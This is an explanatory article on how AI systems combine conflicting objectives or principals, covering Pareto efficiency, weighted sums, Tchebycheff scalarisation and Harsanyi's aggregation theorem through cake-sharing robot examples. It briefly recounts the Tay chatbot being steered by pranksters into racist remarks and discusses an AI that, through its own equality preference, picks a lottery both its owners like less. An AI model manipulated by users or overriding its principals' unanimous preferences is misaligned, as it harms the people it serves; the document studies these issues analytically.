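# Combining several objectives in one AI system: fixed weights, bargaining and Pareto efficiency

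## What does it mean to combine several objectives in one system?

Many AI systems have to serve several people or meet several criteria at once, and the aims often conflict. The system can carry out only one course of action, so somebody has to decide how much each aim counts. Economists study this problem as social choice (how a group's preferences turn into one decision) and as bargaining, while engineers study it as multi-objective optimisation. Much of the mathematics is the same, although the people and the stakes differ.

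Suppose Alice and Bob buy a household robot together. It tidies, cooks, runs errands and divides what it brings home between them. Alice wants the flat quiet after eight, Bob wants it vacuumed every day, and each wants the last slice of any food they share. Before the robot can act sensibly, somebody must specify what counts as a good result for each of them, how large a gain to one justifies a given loss to the other, and whether that trade-off stays fixed or can change as the robot learns more about its surroundings.

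In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider two or more *principals* (people or bodies on whose behalf a system acts) who jointly obtain one system and want to know how much it will favour each of them. The principals might be a family with a team of domestic robots, colleagues who share office software, or nations that share a security system. If they cannot agree on what the shared system should do, each may prefer to build its own. Critch and Russell fear that between nations this could lead to an arms race.

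### Several people, or several criteria

An *objective* is anything the system should promote, and even a single developer can have several that conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The operator wants to generate power, supply farmers with irrigation water and avoid floods, but storing water for the summer raises the lake's level and makes a flood more likely. Wind farms involve a similar conflict, because turbines that produce more power also wear out faster.

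Engineers commonly handle such cases by giving the system one number to maximise. For the reservoir, they might set a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power and a negative reward for each time step in which the farmers go short of water. They train the system, look at what it does, change the numbers and train it again. Hayes and colleagues object that this procedure is half blind, because doubling the reward for power will not necessarily double the power generated. They also object that it leaves engineers guessing at trade-offs that a government should decide.

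Combining objectives into a single number also hides the reasons for a decision. In another of their examples, a robot smashes a vase and can explain only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. A robot that kept its objectives separate could have reported that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the probability of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owners could then tell whether the robot had overestimated the danger to the dog or given it too much weight.

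People can misreport what they want, which creates difficulties that don't arise when a system combines criteria such as power output. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) models one robot that assists many people. The robot pursues some aggregate of everyone's interests while each person pursues their own, so each person may gain by exaggerating their preferences. The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, its users mostly wanted entertainment, and one group of pranksters wanted offensive entertainment. The pranksters sent it many extreme messages, and it was making racist remarks in less than 24 hours.

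People may also disagree about the facts, as well as about what they want. Critch and Russell point out that the earlier work they surveyed on multi-objective decisions had not considered this possibility. Unlike a gearbox, people also have claims to fair treatment. But the distinction is less clear in practice. At the reservoir, farmers care about irrigation and people living on the shore care about flooding, so an engineer who trades one against the other is also settling a dispute between the two groups.

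### Utilities, rewards and policies

The standard way to write down what a principal wants is a *utility function*. It assigns a number to each outcome so that the principal prefers whichever of two gambles has the higher expected number. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions has such a function. Critch and Russell give the example of a cake. Alice's utility is 30 if she gets the whole cake, 20 if she gets half and 0 if she gets none, and Bob values his own share in the same way. The 20 means that Alice is indifferent between half the cake for certain and a gamble that gives her the whole cake with probability two thirds and nothing otherwise, since 2/3 × 30 = 20.

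The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the function as unique only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that we can multiply all of a person's numbers by the same positive constant and then add any constant. For example, multiplying Alice's numbers by 10 and adding 5 turns her 0, 20 and 30 into 5, 205 and 305, but her choices between gambles stay the same. A whole cake scoring 30 on both Alice's and Bob's scales is therefore no evidence that they would enjoy it equally. Any method that adds their numbers together needs a further reason to treat the scales as comparable.

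A *reward function* has a related role in machine learning. It gives a number at each step, or for each finished answer, and designers train the system to raise the total. With several objectives, the reward becomes a list of numbers, one for each, so the reservoir's controller receives separate figures for power, irrigation and flooding.

A *policy* is a rule for what the system does after every possible history of observations and actions. Alice and Bob need to agree on a policy, not just on today's chores, because the robot will meet situations that neither of them is there to judge. A policy may include a *lottery*, a random choice with known probabilities, such as tossing a coin to decide who gets the cake.

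To compare policies before the robot acts, each principal needs a *prior*, the probabilities they assign to what the robot will encounter. If Alice thinks guests will come most weekends and Bob thinks they hardly ever will, they may value the same policy differently even where they have the same tastes.

The *discount factor*, usually written γ, multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. The value of a policy is the expectation of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the first reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts for 8.1. With γ = 0.5 it counts for 2.5, so somebody with the lower factor will give up much more future reward to get something now.

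### Which compromises are efficient?

The robot can now give the whole cake to Alice, give Alice and Bob half each, or give the whole cake to Bob. These options are worth (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30), with Alice's utility first.

An option is *Pareto-efficient* if no available alternative is better for at least one principal and worse for none. Many papers call such options "Pareto-optimal", which is slightly misleading because a problem can have many of them and they need not be good in any other respect. Similarly, a policy is Pareto-efficient if no other available policy gives at least one principal more expected utility and none less, with each principal's expected utility calculated from their own probabilities.

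The cake options can be plotted on a graph, with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The point (20, 20) lies above and to the right of the straight line joining (30, 0) and (0, 30). An option is inefficient if another point is higher and no further left, or further right and no lower. All three options are efficient, because moving from (30, 0) to another option reduces Alice's utility, moving from (0, 30) reduces Bob's, and moving from (20, 20) gives one person 10 more and the other 20 less.

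By choosing between options with a lottery, the robot can also reach the points between them. If it tosses a fair coin to decide between giving Alice everything and cutting the cake in half, the expected utilities are (25, 10), halfway between those two options. With lotteries included, the *Pareto frontier*, the set of all efficient results, consists of two straight segments that meet at (20, 20).

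A coin toss between the two extremes gives (15, 15) on average, so both Alice and Bob would rather have half the cake for certain. Each possible result of the toss is efficient once it has happened, but the toss itself is inefficient *ex ante*, that is, before the system has acted or observed anything. Ex ante efficiency is the stricter test. If a lottery meets it, every result the lottery can produce is also efficient, because otherwise replacing an inefficient result with a better one would improve the lottery.

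Some papers use a looser standard, under which an option is *weakly efficient* if no available alternative is strictly better for every principal. Suppose the cake comes with a marzipan pig worth 5 to Bob and nothing to Alice, and the robot gives Alice the cake and throws the pig away. The result, (30, 0), is weakly efficient because no option gives Alice more than 30. It is not efficient, because giving Bob the pig would have produced (30, 5), which is better for him and no worse for Alice.

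Efficiency rules out waste and very little else. For example, giving Alice the whole cake every time is efficient. Crooked Timber's *Economics as a moral science* (2013) makes the same complaint about the use of the criterion in economics. A change that makes the very rich richer and leaves people in misery just as miserable counts as an improvement, and the criterion does not take into account whether the starting point was fair. This is a sound objection to treating efficiency as sufficient, but it gives no reason to accept an inefficient policy when another would make someone better off and no one worse off.

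An advantage of the criterion's narrowness is that the arbitrary scales don't affect it, because it compares Alice's utilities only with her own and Bob's only with his. If all of Bob's utilities are multiplied by ten, the options become (30, 0), (20, 200) and (0, 300), and the same three are still efficient. The scales become a problem only when somebody has to choose among the efficient options.

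### Choosing a point, and keeping to it

That choice is unavoidable because no single option maximizes every objective. According to *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the frontier is extremely large in many complex problems, and researchers often settle for a good approximation of it. Even if Alice and Bob knew the whole frontier, they would still need a way to judge how well they are doing as a group when their interests differ, a problem Sen (1999) raised for whole societies in his Nobel lecture.

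The main methods for combining objectives fall into three families. A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a number and maximises the total. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this form under certain conditions. A bargaining solution picks a compromise based on how much each party gains over the *disagreement point*, which is what each gets if they reach no agreement. John Nash's version maximises the product of those gains. A voting rule uses each person's ranking of the options and ignores how strongly they feel.

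A *scalarisation* is a formula that turns several objective values into one number for the system to maximise. The most familiar is the weighted sum, and its weights are *fixed* if the designers set them once and they do not change as the system acts. Hayes and colleagues call the formula a utility function, which suits a single user with several criteria but gets confusing when Alice and Bob each have their own utility function. Fickinger and colleagues mention a scalarisation that is not a weighted sum, the egalitarian rule, which maximises the smallest payoff.

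The egalitarian rule and the equally weighted sum both select cutting the cake in half. This gives a smallest payoff of 20 and a total of 40, compared with 0 and 30 for the other options. A vote doesn't settle the choice, because Alice and Bob rank the options in opposite orders, so every contest between two options ends in a tie.

The cake calls for one decision, but the robot will be in the flat for years. In one sense, a compromise that is efficient at the start must still look efficient as the system acts and learns. Suppose that some months later, in circumstances that both principals had thought possible, a different course would be better for Alice and no worse for Bob. They could have included that course in the policy from the start, so the policy they chose was never efficient. This argument assumes that both keep their original utility functions and revise their probabilities consistently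 as evidence comes in.

The weights that describe a compromise at the start may not describe it later. Critch and Russell prove that when principals begin with different beliefs, an efficient policy may have to shift priority between them as observations arrive. A robot that recalculated its policy every morning with its original weights could therefore depart from the agreement. The principals may also want to abandon it. If Alice and Bob agree to toss a coin to decide whether Alice gets the whole cake or each gets half, and Alice wins, the result is still efficient, but Bob now has a reason to ask for another toss.

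## Why use a weighted sum?

According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that trade off several objectives, most scalarisation methods in reinforcement learning use weighted sums because they are simple. Two mathematical results also support using weighted sums, but people often confuse the two.

The supporting-weights result implies that, if the system may use lotteries, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' utilities, but the weights may differ from one decision to the next. Under Harsanyi's theorem, a single set of weights fits every choice the system makes if its preferences as a whole are coherent and respect the principals' unanimous judgements.

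### Finding the weights behind a compromise

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot gives weight w to Alice's utility and 1 − w to Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30w, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − w). Cutting it in half scores 20w + 20(1 − w), which is always 20. The robot therefore gives Alice everything if w is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if w is below 1/3, and cuts the cake in half if w is in between.

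On the graph of the two utilities, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. Maximising the score means sliding this line up and to the right as far as possible while it still touches the set of attainable points. More weight on Alice makes the line steeper. With equal weights, the line last touches the set at the corner (20, 20), and with a weight of 0.8 on Alice, it last touches at (30, 0).

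This works for every efficient policy because, with lotteries included, the attainable set is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. No attainable point lies above and to the right of an efficient policy's point, where both people would be better off. That region and the attainable set are both convex and don't overlap, so by a standard theorem of geometry, some straight line separates them. The line passes through the efficient policy's point. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region where both people do better. Its slope gives the two weights, so neither weight is negative. With more than two principals, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

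The argument starts from a policy and finds the weights afterwards. Alice and Bob might split a cake equally after haggling or out of habit, and an observer could still find weights that fit the split. Those weights would describe the compromise, even though Alice and Bob didn't use them to reach it.

### Ties and zero weights

When w is exactly 2/3, giving Alice everything and cutting the cake in half both score 20. So does every lottery between them, including the coin toss worth (25, 10). The line of equal scores lies along one side of the frontier, so the weights don't determine which of these options to choose. If Alice and Bob have agreed on that coin toss, w must be 2/3, and the robot also needs a separate instruction to toss the coin. If an engineer slowly raises Alice's weight from 1/2, nothing changes until it passes 2/3, and then Bob loses his half of the cake at once.

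If one person's weight is zero, maximizing the sum guarantees only weak efficiency. With no weight on Bob, (30, 5) and (30, 0) both score 30, so the robot may throw away the marzipan pig that only he wants. Positive weights on both people prevent this, because any change that helped one and hurt neither would raise the sum.

Requiring every weight to be positive makes some efficient policies unreachable. Suppose the frontier is a quarter of a circle running from (10, 0) to (0, 10). At (10, 0) the curve is vertical, so if we move a short way along it, Alice loses almost nothing and Bob gains noticeably more. With any positive weight on Bob, a small enough move raises the weighted sum, so only a weight of zero selects (10, 0).

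*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact rule for convex sets. A result is efficient if and only if it remains after some finite series of rounds. In each round, the planner maximises a weighted sum among the results left from the previous round. Weights may be zero in the early rounds but must all be positive in the last. For example, the planner could first maximise Alice's utility alone and then use equal weights to break ties.

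Treating a zero weight as the limit of smaller and smaller positive weights reaches every efficient result, as Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953, but it can also reach inefficient ones. Che and colleagues describe a case with three people in which this happens. The problem does not arise when the system chooses among finitely many policies and lotteries over them, as in the cake example. The frontier then consists of flat faces and corners, and each efficient point maximizes the weighted sum for some set of positive weights.

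### What goes wrong without lotteries

Suppose the robot can't use lotteries and must choose between (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Neither of the other options dominates (4, 4), because each makes one person worse off. But no weights select (4, 4). It always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, because either Alice or Bob must have a weight of at least 1/2. On the graph, (4, 4) lies in a dent below the line joining the other two points, and engineers call a frontier with such a dent *non-convex*.

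If the robot may toss a coin, it is right to ignore (4, 4). A fair toss between the extremes gives Alice and Bob 5 each in expectation, so (4, 4) is not efficient ex ante. If the decision comes up every day and Alice and Bob care only about their totals, the robot can achieve a similar effect by favouring Alice on odd days and Bob on even days, which gives each an average of 5.

Neither trick is much help to an engineer who has to build one bridge and wants it to be a good compromise. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) concerns such problems, in which a designer decides where to put material so that a structure is stiff but uses little of it. The paper states that varying the weights can recover every efficient design if the set of attainable results, enlarged to include every result worse than one of them, is convex.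 Recent research cited in the paper indicates that this condition fails in topology optimization where curves of locally efficient designs cross.

The paper's method instead optimises one objective while setting limits on the others. In the three-option example, requiring at least 4 for Bob and maximising Alice's utility selects (4, 4).

Weighted sums can miss most of a non-convex frontier. *SURF* (2026) tested evenly spaced weights on two smoothly curved non-convex frontiers, one of them a quarter-circle. The weighted sums found only the two endpoints of each. An alternative formula, Tchebycheff scalarisation, found 16 distinct points on each.

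### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation, the usual remedy for a dented frontier, judges an option by its worst shortfall. It starts from an *ideal point*, which combines the best value of each objective taken separately. In the example this is (10, 10), although no option provides it. *Divide and Learn* (2026) gives the formula

score(x) = the largest of wᵢ |fᵢ(x) − zᵢ|,

where fᵢ(x) is the value of objective i under option x, zᵢ is its ideal value and wᵢ is its weight. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

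With weights of 1/2, the option (10, 0) leaves Alice no shortfall and Bob a shortfall of 10, so it scores 5. The option (0, 10) also scores 5. The middle option leaves each of them 6 short and scores 3, so it wins with the lowest score. It wins for any weight on Alice between 3/8 and 5/8.

Points with equal weighted sums form a straight line, which cannot touch the inside of a dent in the Pareto front without first hitting the dent's edges. Points with equal Tchebycheff scores instead form a right-angled corner, which fits into a dent of any shape, as *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes in its discussion of optimisation methods.

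The formula also has a drawback. Suppose that (4, 6) joins the list of options. With equal weights it scores 3, the same as (4, 4), because Alice's shortfall is still 6 and Bob's improvement doesn't affect the score. The system might therefore choose (4, 4), which is only weakly efficient. *Few for Many* (2024) proves the same limit for a variant that looks for several solutions at once. The solutions are all weakly efficient, but guaranteeing full efficiency requires a further condition, such as there being only one best set of solutions.

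Another drawback is that the formula needs the ideal point, which is not readily available in reinforcement learning. *GraphAllocBench* used an estimate that changed during training. The formula is also harder to optimise because it switches suddenly from one objective's shortfall to another's. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) proposes a smoothed version to deal with this. In the *GraphAllocBench* tests, this version was the most robust of the formulas when frontiers were badly dented.

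How much this matters depends on whether the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Tchebycheff scalarisation to improve agent harnesses, the software around a language model that lets it carry out tasks. On one security benchmark, the frontier in early rounds of the search contained only two harnesses, each better than the other on one objective. By the last round one harness was best on both, so there was little for a weighted sum to miss. Tchebycheff scalarisation still helped guide the search by rejecting changes that improved one objective by sacrificing the other.

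When the objectives are people's utilities, designers also have to decide whether to apply the formula before or after a lottery. If a robot applies it to expected utilities, the coin toss worth (5, 5) scores 2.5 (lower is better) and beats (4, 4). But if the robot scores only final outcomes, either result of the toss scores 5, so it will choose (4, 4), which both Alice and Bob like less than the toss.

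### One set of weights for every choice

The supporting-weights result lets the robot use different weights for different decisions, but doing so can be wasteful. Suppose Bob's sister may visit on Saturday, and Alice and Bob both put the chance at one half. If she comes, the robot has to choose between a plan worth 12 to each of them and a plan worth 30 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If she doesn't, it has to choose between a plan worth 12 to each of them and a plan worth 10 to Alice and 30 to Bob.

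A robot that follows the egalitarian rule, maximising the smaller payoff, will choose 12 each in both cases. Each choice is efficient among the options available on the day, so each maximises some weighted sum, but the weight on Alice must be at most 0.1 if the sister comes and at least 0.9 if she doesn't. A robot that used equal weights in both cases would have chosen (30, 10) or (10, 30), which gives Alice and Bob 20 each on average, so on Friday both would have preferred that robot.

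Applying the egalitarian rule to the whole policy on Friday could avoid the loss, because 20 each then ranks above 12 each. But if the sister arrived after that, applying the rule again would mean abandoning that policy and going back to 12 each.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave general conditions under which the weights have to stay the same. His theorem has three premises:

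- Each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory.
- The preferences of the aggregate, which might be a government, a moral observer or a robot, satisfy them too.
- Whenever every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the aggregate. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists the axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C (transitivity). If one lottery lies between two others in its ranking, some mixture of those two is as good as the one in the middle (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two it prefers (independence). The egalitarian robot violates independence because it prefers 12 each to (30, 10) when either would be certain, but reverses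 this preference when each is one half of a larger gamble.

Given the three premises, the aggregate's utility function U must have the form

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utility functions and c and the weights are constants. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to AI agents and stresses that the same weights hold regardless of the state and the policy. This is far more than the supporting-weights result provides. That result needs no assumption about the robot's preferences, only that the policy it ends up with is efficient. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the robot has coherent preferences between all possible lotteries, including ones it will never meet.

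### Why the utilities add up

In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use a two-person example to explain why these premises produce a sum and not, say, a product. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether they both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the other, it decides which one gets the fruit they like and which one gets a coconut.

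Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Each is therefore indifferent between the lotteries, so the aggregate must be too. If it scores two coconuts at 0, its score for an apple and a strawberry must equal the sum of its scores for Ann's apple alone and Bob's strawberry alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the aggregate must rank lotteries as she does, so its score for her apple is her utility multiplied by a constant. That constant is her weight, which is how much the aggregate score rises when Ann moves from the bottom of her scale to the top while Bob stays at the bottom of his.

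Hänni gives a short proof for any finite number of outcomes and people. He writes each utility function as a row of numbers, one for each outcome. If the aggregate's row is not a weighted sum of the individuals' rows plus a constant, then by linear algebra some small shift of probability between outcomes changes the aggregate's expected utility but no individual's. Every individual is then indifferent between the lotteries before and after the shift, but the aggregate is not, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

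The cake example shows such a shift if we add a fourth outcome, in which the robot drops the cake and nobody gets any. Tossing a coin for the whole cake is worth 15 each to Alice and Bob. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of half each and a 1/4 chance of a dropped cake is also worth 15 each, since 3/4 × 20 = 15. Both people are indifferent between the two lotteries, and the unweighted sum of their utilities is 30 for either one. Now suppose the designers value equality for its own sake and add a bonus of 10 for cutting the cake in half. The coin toss still scores 30, but the lottery that risks dropping the cake scores 3/4 × 50 = 37.5. The robot is no longer indifferent, so it violates the third premise.

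### Which condition makes the weights positive?

Pareto indifference alone does not determine the signs of the weights. Hänni points out that maximising the negative of the sum of everyone's utilities also satisfies it, and a robot built to do this would harm its owners as much as possible. Harsanyi acknowledged in a note that formally ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) shows how stronger conditions restrict the weights. If the aggregate must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every individual does, the weights are zero or positive. If it must also rank the first lottery strictly higher when at least one of those individuals strictly prefers it, all the weights are positive. The two requirements together, called *strong Pareto*, are the natural condition for a shared robot, since they rule out both harming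 Bob and ignoring him.

Pitis keeps the weaker condition, Pareto indifference, because a group may include somebody whose wishes should count for nothing or count against an option. His example is a sociopath whose preferences the aggregate reverses. This may be sensible for a public system, but it means that Harsanyi's theorem can apply without every principal having a positive weight.

Even positive weights need not be unique. If Alice and Bob have the same preferences, weights of 1/2 and 1/2 lead to the same choices as weights of 9/10 and 1/10. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, by d'Aspremont and Mongin, describes a condition called *independent prospects*, which requires that for each person there are two lotteries such that the person prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. Under this condition, the weights are fixed apart from a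 common multiplier, as Pivato also explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*.

### Can an AI choose what everyone disprefers?

The equality bonus can also make the robot choose an option that both Alice and Bob like less. If the chance of half a cake each falls from 75% to 70%, and the chance of a dropped cake rises to 30%, the lottery is worth 14 each to Alice and Bob. They would both rather toss a coin for the whole cake, which is worth 15 to each of them. But the robot scores the lottery at 0.7 × 50 = 35 and the coin toss at 30, so it chooses the lottery.

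*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to advanced AI. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that such a system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The post replaces Pareto indifference with a condition that is harder to reject: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, so must the AI. It also assumes that everyone agrees on at least one pair of options. If so, an AI that does not maximise a weighted sum will prefer some option that everyone likes less than an alternative.

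This condition implies Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. If we mix a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must prefer it too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the AI cannot prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it cannot prefer A to B, so it must be indifferent between them.

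The post uses the result to argue against making the AI value equality beyond what individuals want. It accepts that a preference of the AI's own would be harmless if it only broke ties. But a preference strong enough to appear in the AI's utility function can outweigh a small unanimous preference the other way, as happened with the dropped cake. Equality can still count through the individuals' own utilities. If Alice dislikes eating cake while Bob has none, her utility function should already reflect that.

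Several readers thought the post overstated its case. One asked how likely the bad choice was to arise and how much would be lost if it did, since a strategy with a possible bad result may still be the best available. This is a fair reply to the post's more dramatic wording. The theorem guarantees that a conflict exists somewhere among all possible lotteries, but not that the AI will ever face it or that the loss will be large. The post's defence was that nobody could rely on the AI never meeting such a case. A special rule that made the AI choose whatever is best for everyone, when such an option exists, would be an improvement, but the AI's preferences would then violate the axioms.

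Another way out is to reject the premise that unanimity should be respected when the choice is between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that some philosophers accept unanimity only about outcomes that are certain. These philosophers could defend the robot's choice by pointing out that the coin toss is sure to leave somebody with no cake, while the lottery has a 70% chance of giving half to both. This defence is somewhat convincing for a government, which may have aims that it does not hold on behalf of any particular citizen. It is less convincing for a household robot, because Alice and Bob have all the information the robot has about the two gambles, and neither of them wants the one it chooses.

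Others reject the independence axiom for the aggregate, as the economist Peter Diamond did on grounds of fairness. A comment on the LessWrong post gives an example with two agents. One values only a universe that is at least 90% paperclips, and the other values only a universe that is at least 90% staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither worse off in expectation than fighting would has to prefer a fifty-fifty lottery between the two universes to either one for certain. No weighted sum can produce this preference, because the lottery's score is the average of the two universes' scores, and an average can't exceed both.

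The frontier here is flat, and the agents want a particular point in the middle of it. One suggestion was to toss the coin before building the AI and then give the AI the winner's utility function. Both agents would get the chances they had agreed on, and the AI would satisfy all the axioms. The objection was that such an AI would not embody the agents' joint preferences, because the agents would have made the compromise themselves, using a method that the AI's own preferences could not reproduce. That is correct, but it matters only to someone who wants the compromise to come from the AI itself. Tossing the coin first is good enough for two parties who need an efficient agreement.

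### What the theorem leaves out

In all the lotteries above, Alice and Bob agreed about the odds. Pitis points out that Harsanyi's theorem implicitly requires every individual and the aggregate to use the same probabilities. One way to justify this is to have the AI work out what each principal would prefer if they accepted the AI's probabilities, as the LessWrong post also does. If the principals keep their own probabilities, the theorem fails, and the fixed weights can fail too.

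The post's argument also depends on a fixed population with fixed preferences. If the AI serves whoever exists at a given time, people or the AI itself could shift the total by creating, removing or changing individuals. The author added this assumption after a reader raised it, and suggested that the AI should draw its values from the people alive when it starts. That would keep the AI's aims consistent over time but would leave everyone born later out of the sum.

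The theorem does not supply the weights, which is its most practical gap. A robot could give Alice a weight of 0.5 or 0.999 and satisfy every premise, including strong Pareto. With 0.999, she would get the whole cake every time. Harsanyi noted that his postulates allow value judgements to influence the relative weights. The weights also depend on the scale used for each person's utility, which is one reason Amartya Sen and John Weymark disputed the theorem's use as an argument for utilitarianism.

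The same gap appeared in the discussion of the LessWrong post. A reader raised the "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, so that a simple sum would direct everything to it. The reply was that the designers could multiply the monster's utility by a small coefficient. The AI would still satisfy the theorem, but the designers would need another reason for the size of the coefficient.

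## How can the weights be set when utility scales are not comparable?

Suppose the robot has three ways to spend a Saturday, worth (10, 0), (0, 8) and (6, 5), with Alice's utility first. With equal weights, the totals are 10, 8 and 11, so the robot chooses the third option. Multiplying Alice's utilities by ten changes none of her preferences, but the totals become 100, 8 and 65, so the robot now chooses the first option, Alice's favourite. A weight of 1/10 on Alice would undo the change. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scales. This requires an *interpersonal comparison* of utility, a judgement about how much a gain to one person matters compared with a gain to another.

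Anyone who builds a robot that always reaches a decision has to compare utilities between people. Mongin reports the philosopher John Broome's argument that this comparison enters Harsanyi's theorem through completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked. Such a robot can rank a pair in which Alice does better under one option and Bob under the other, so it must have some rate of exchange between their utilities. Mongin thinks the assumption of comparability is harder to locate than that, but he agrees that it is hidden in the premises.

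Mongin also proves that one person must be a dictator, whose strict preferences the robot always follows, if the robot's ranking meets three conditions. Rescaling one person's utilities must never change the ranking, the ranking of any two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two, and the ranking must satisfy strong Pareto. Mongin first shows that the robot must be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. If Alice and Bob both had positive weights, we could take two options they disagree about and reverse the robot's ranking by multiplying one person's utilities by a large enough number. That would violate the first condition, so only one weight can be positive.

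### Are Harsanyi's weights utilitarian?

Harsanyi presented his theorem as support for utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being and counts everyone equally. Sen and Weymark objected that the theorem adds up utilities derived from choices between gambles, not well-being. For example, Alice's choices give her a utility of 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one. Half a cake may give her exactly half the well-being of a whole one, and have more than half the utility only because she dislikes risk.

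Weymark added that the axioms don't require anyone to use expected utilities. If we square all of Alice's expected utilities (assuming none is negative), the new numbers rank her lotteries in the same order. The robot's score would then contain the square root of Alice's new number, so it would no longer be a weighted sum. On this view, the sum in Harsanyi's theorem reflects a convenient choice of representation and has no moral significance.

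Sen also objected that Harsanyi's theorem finds weights to fit one given set of utility functions, whereas a classical utilitarian uses equal weights whatever the functions are. Mongin, and later d'Aspremont and Mongin, answer this by letting the functions vary and adding an axiom called *anonymity*, under which swapping people's utility levels makes no difference. The robot must then be indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the weights must be equal. But only someone who already believes that 10 on Alice's scale matters as much as 10 on Bob's has a reason to accept the axiom.

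Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer the objection about well-being by starting with a utilitarian observer, who has a measure of each person's well-being and ranks riskless outcomes by the total. They assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, the extended ranking maximises a weighted sum of utilities. It must also rank riskless outcomes by total well-being, so one unit more for Alice always makes up for one unit less for Bob, however well off they are. If Alice's utility were a curved function of her well-being, this rate of exchange would vary with how well off she was. So, under some technical conditions, each person's utility must be a straight-line function of their well-being. Any other observer who satisfies the premises must then maximise a weighted sum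 of the same well-being measures, although the weights may be unequal.

Harsanyi's proof is weakest where it moves from certain outcomes to lotteries. A utilitarian who thinks Alice is too cautious might want the robot to maximise her expected well-being, even by taking gambles she would refuse. Such a utilitarian rejects Harsanyi's Pareto condition, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves questions whether there was an exact scale of well-being that Harsanyi failed to capture. She argues, tentatively, that the early utilitarians had not settled on one of several possible scales. If so, Harsanyi could choose the scale that comes from gambles, and the dispute is about what a word means. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers another reply, by Broome and Mathias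 Risse. He concedes that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but argues that it falls short on normative grounds.

Greaves's reply is probably good enough for a household robot, since Alice and Bob may be happy for the robot to go by their choices between gambles. But she sets aside comparisons between people, which the robot's designers need. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016) start from a single ranking that includes comparisons between people as well as within each person's life, and prove that it uniquely determines the social ranking.

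### Range normalisation

The simplest way to get a common scale is to give each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. An option with utility u then scores

(u − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

*Range normalisation*, also called the zero-one rule, divides Alice's utilities by 10 and Bob's by 8 in the Saturday example. The option (6, 5) scores 0.6 + 0.625 = 1.225 and the other two score 1 each, so the robot chooses (6, 5). Multiplying Alice's utilities by ten no longer has any effect.

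Relative utilitarianism normalises everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and then adds them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) give this rule an axiomatic defence in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They start from the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow imposed on any method of forming a group ranking. Arrow proved that no method can satisfy all of these conditions unless one person is a dictator. Dhillon and Mertens weaken the conditions, apply them to preferences over lotteries, and prove that only relative utilitarianism satisfies the weaker versions.

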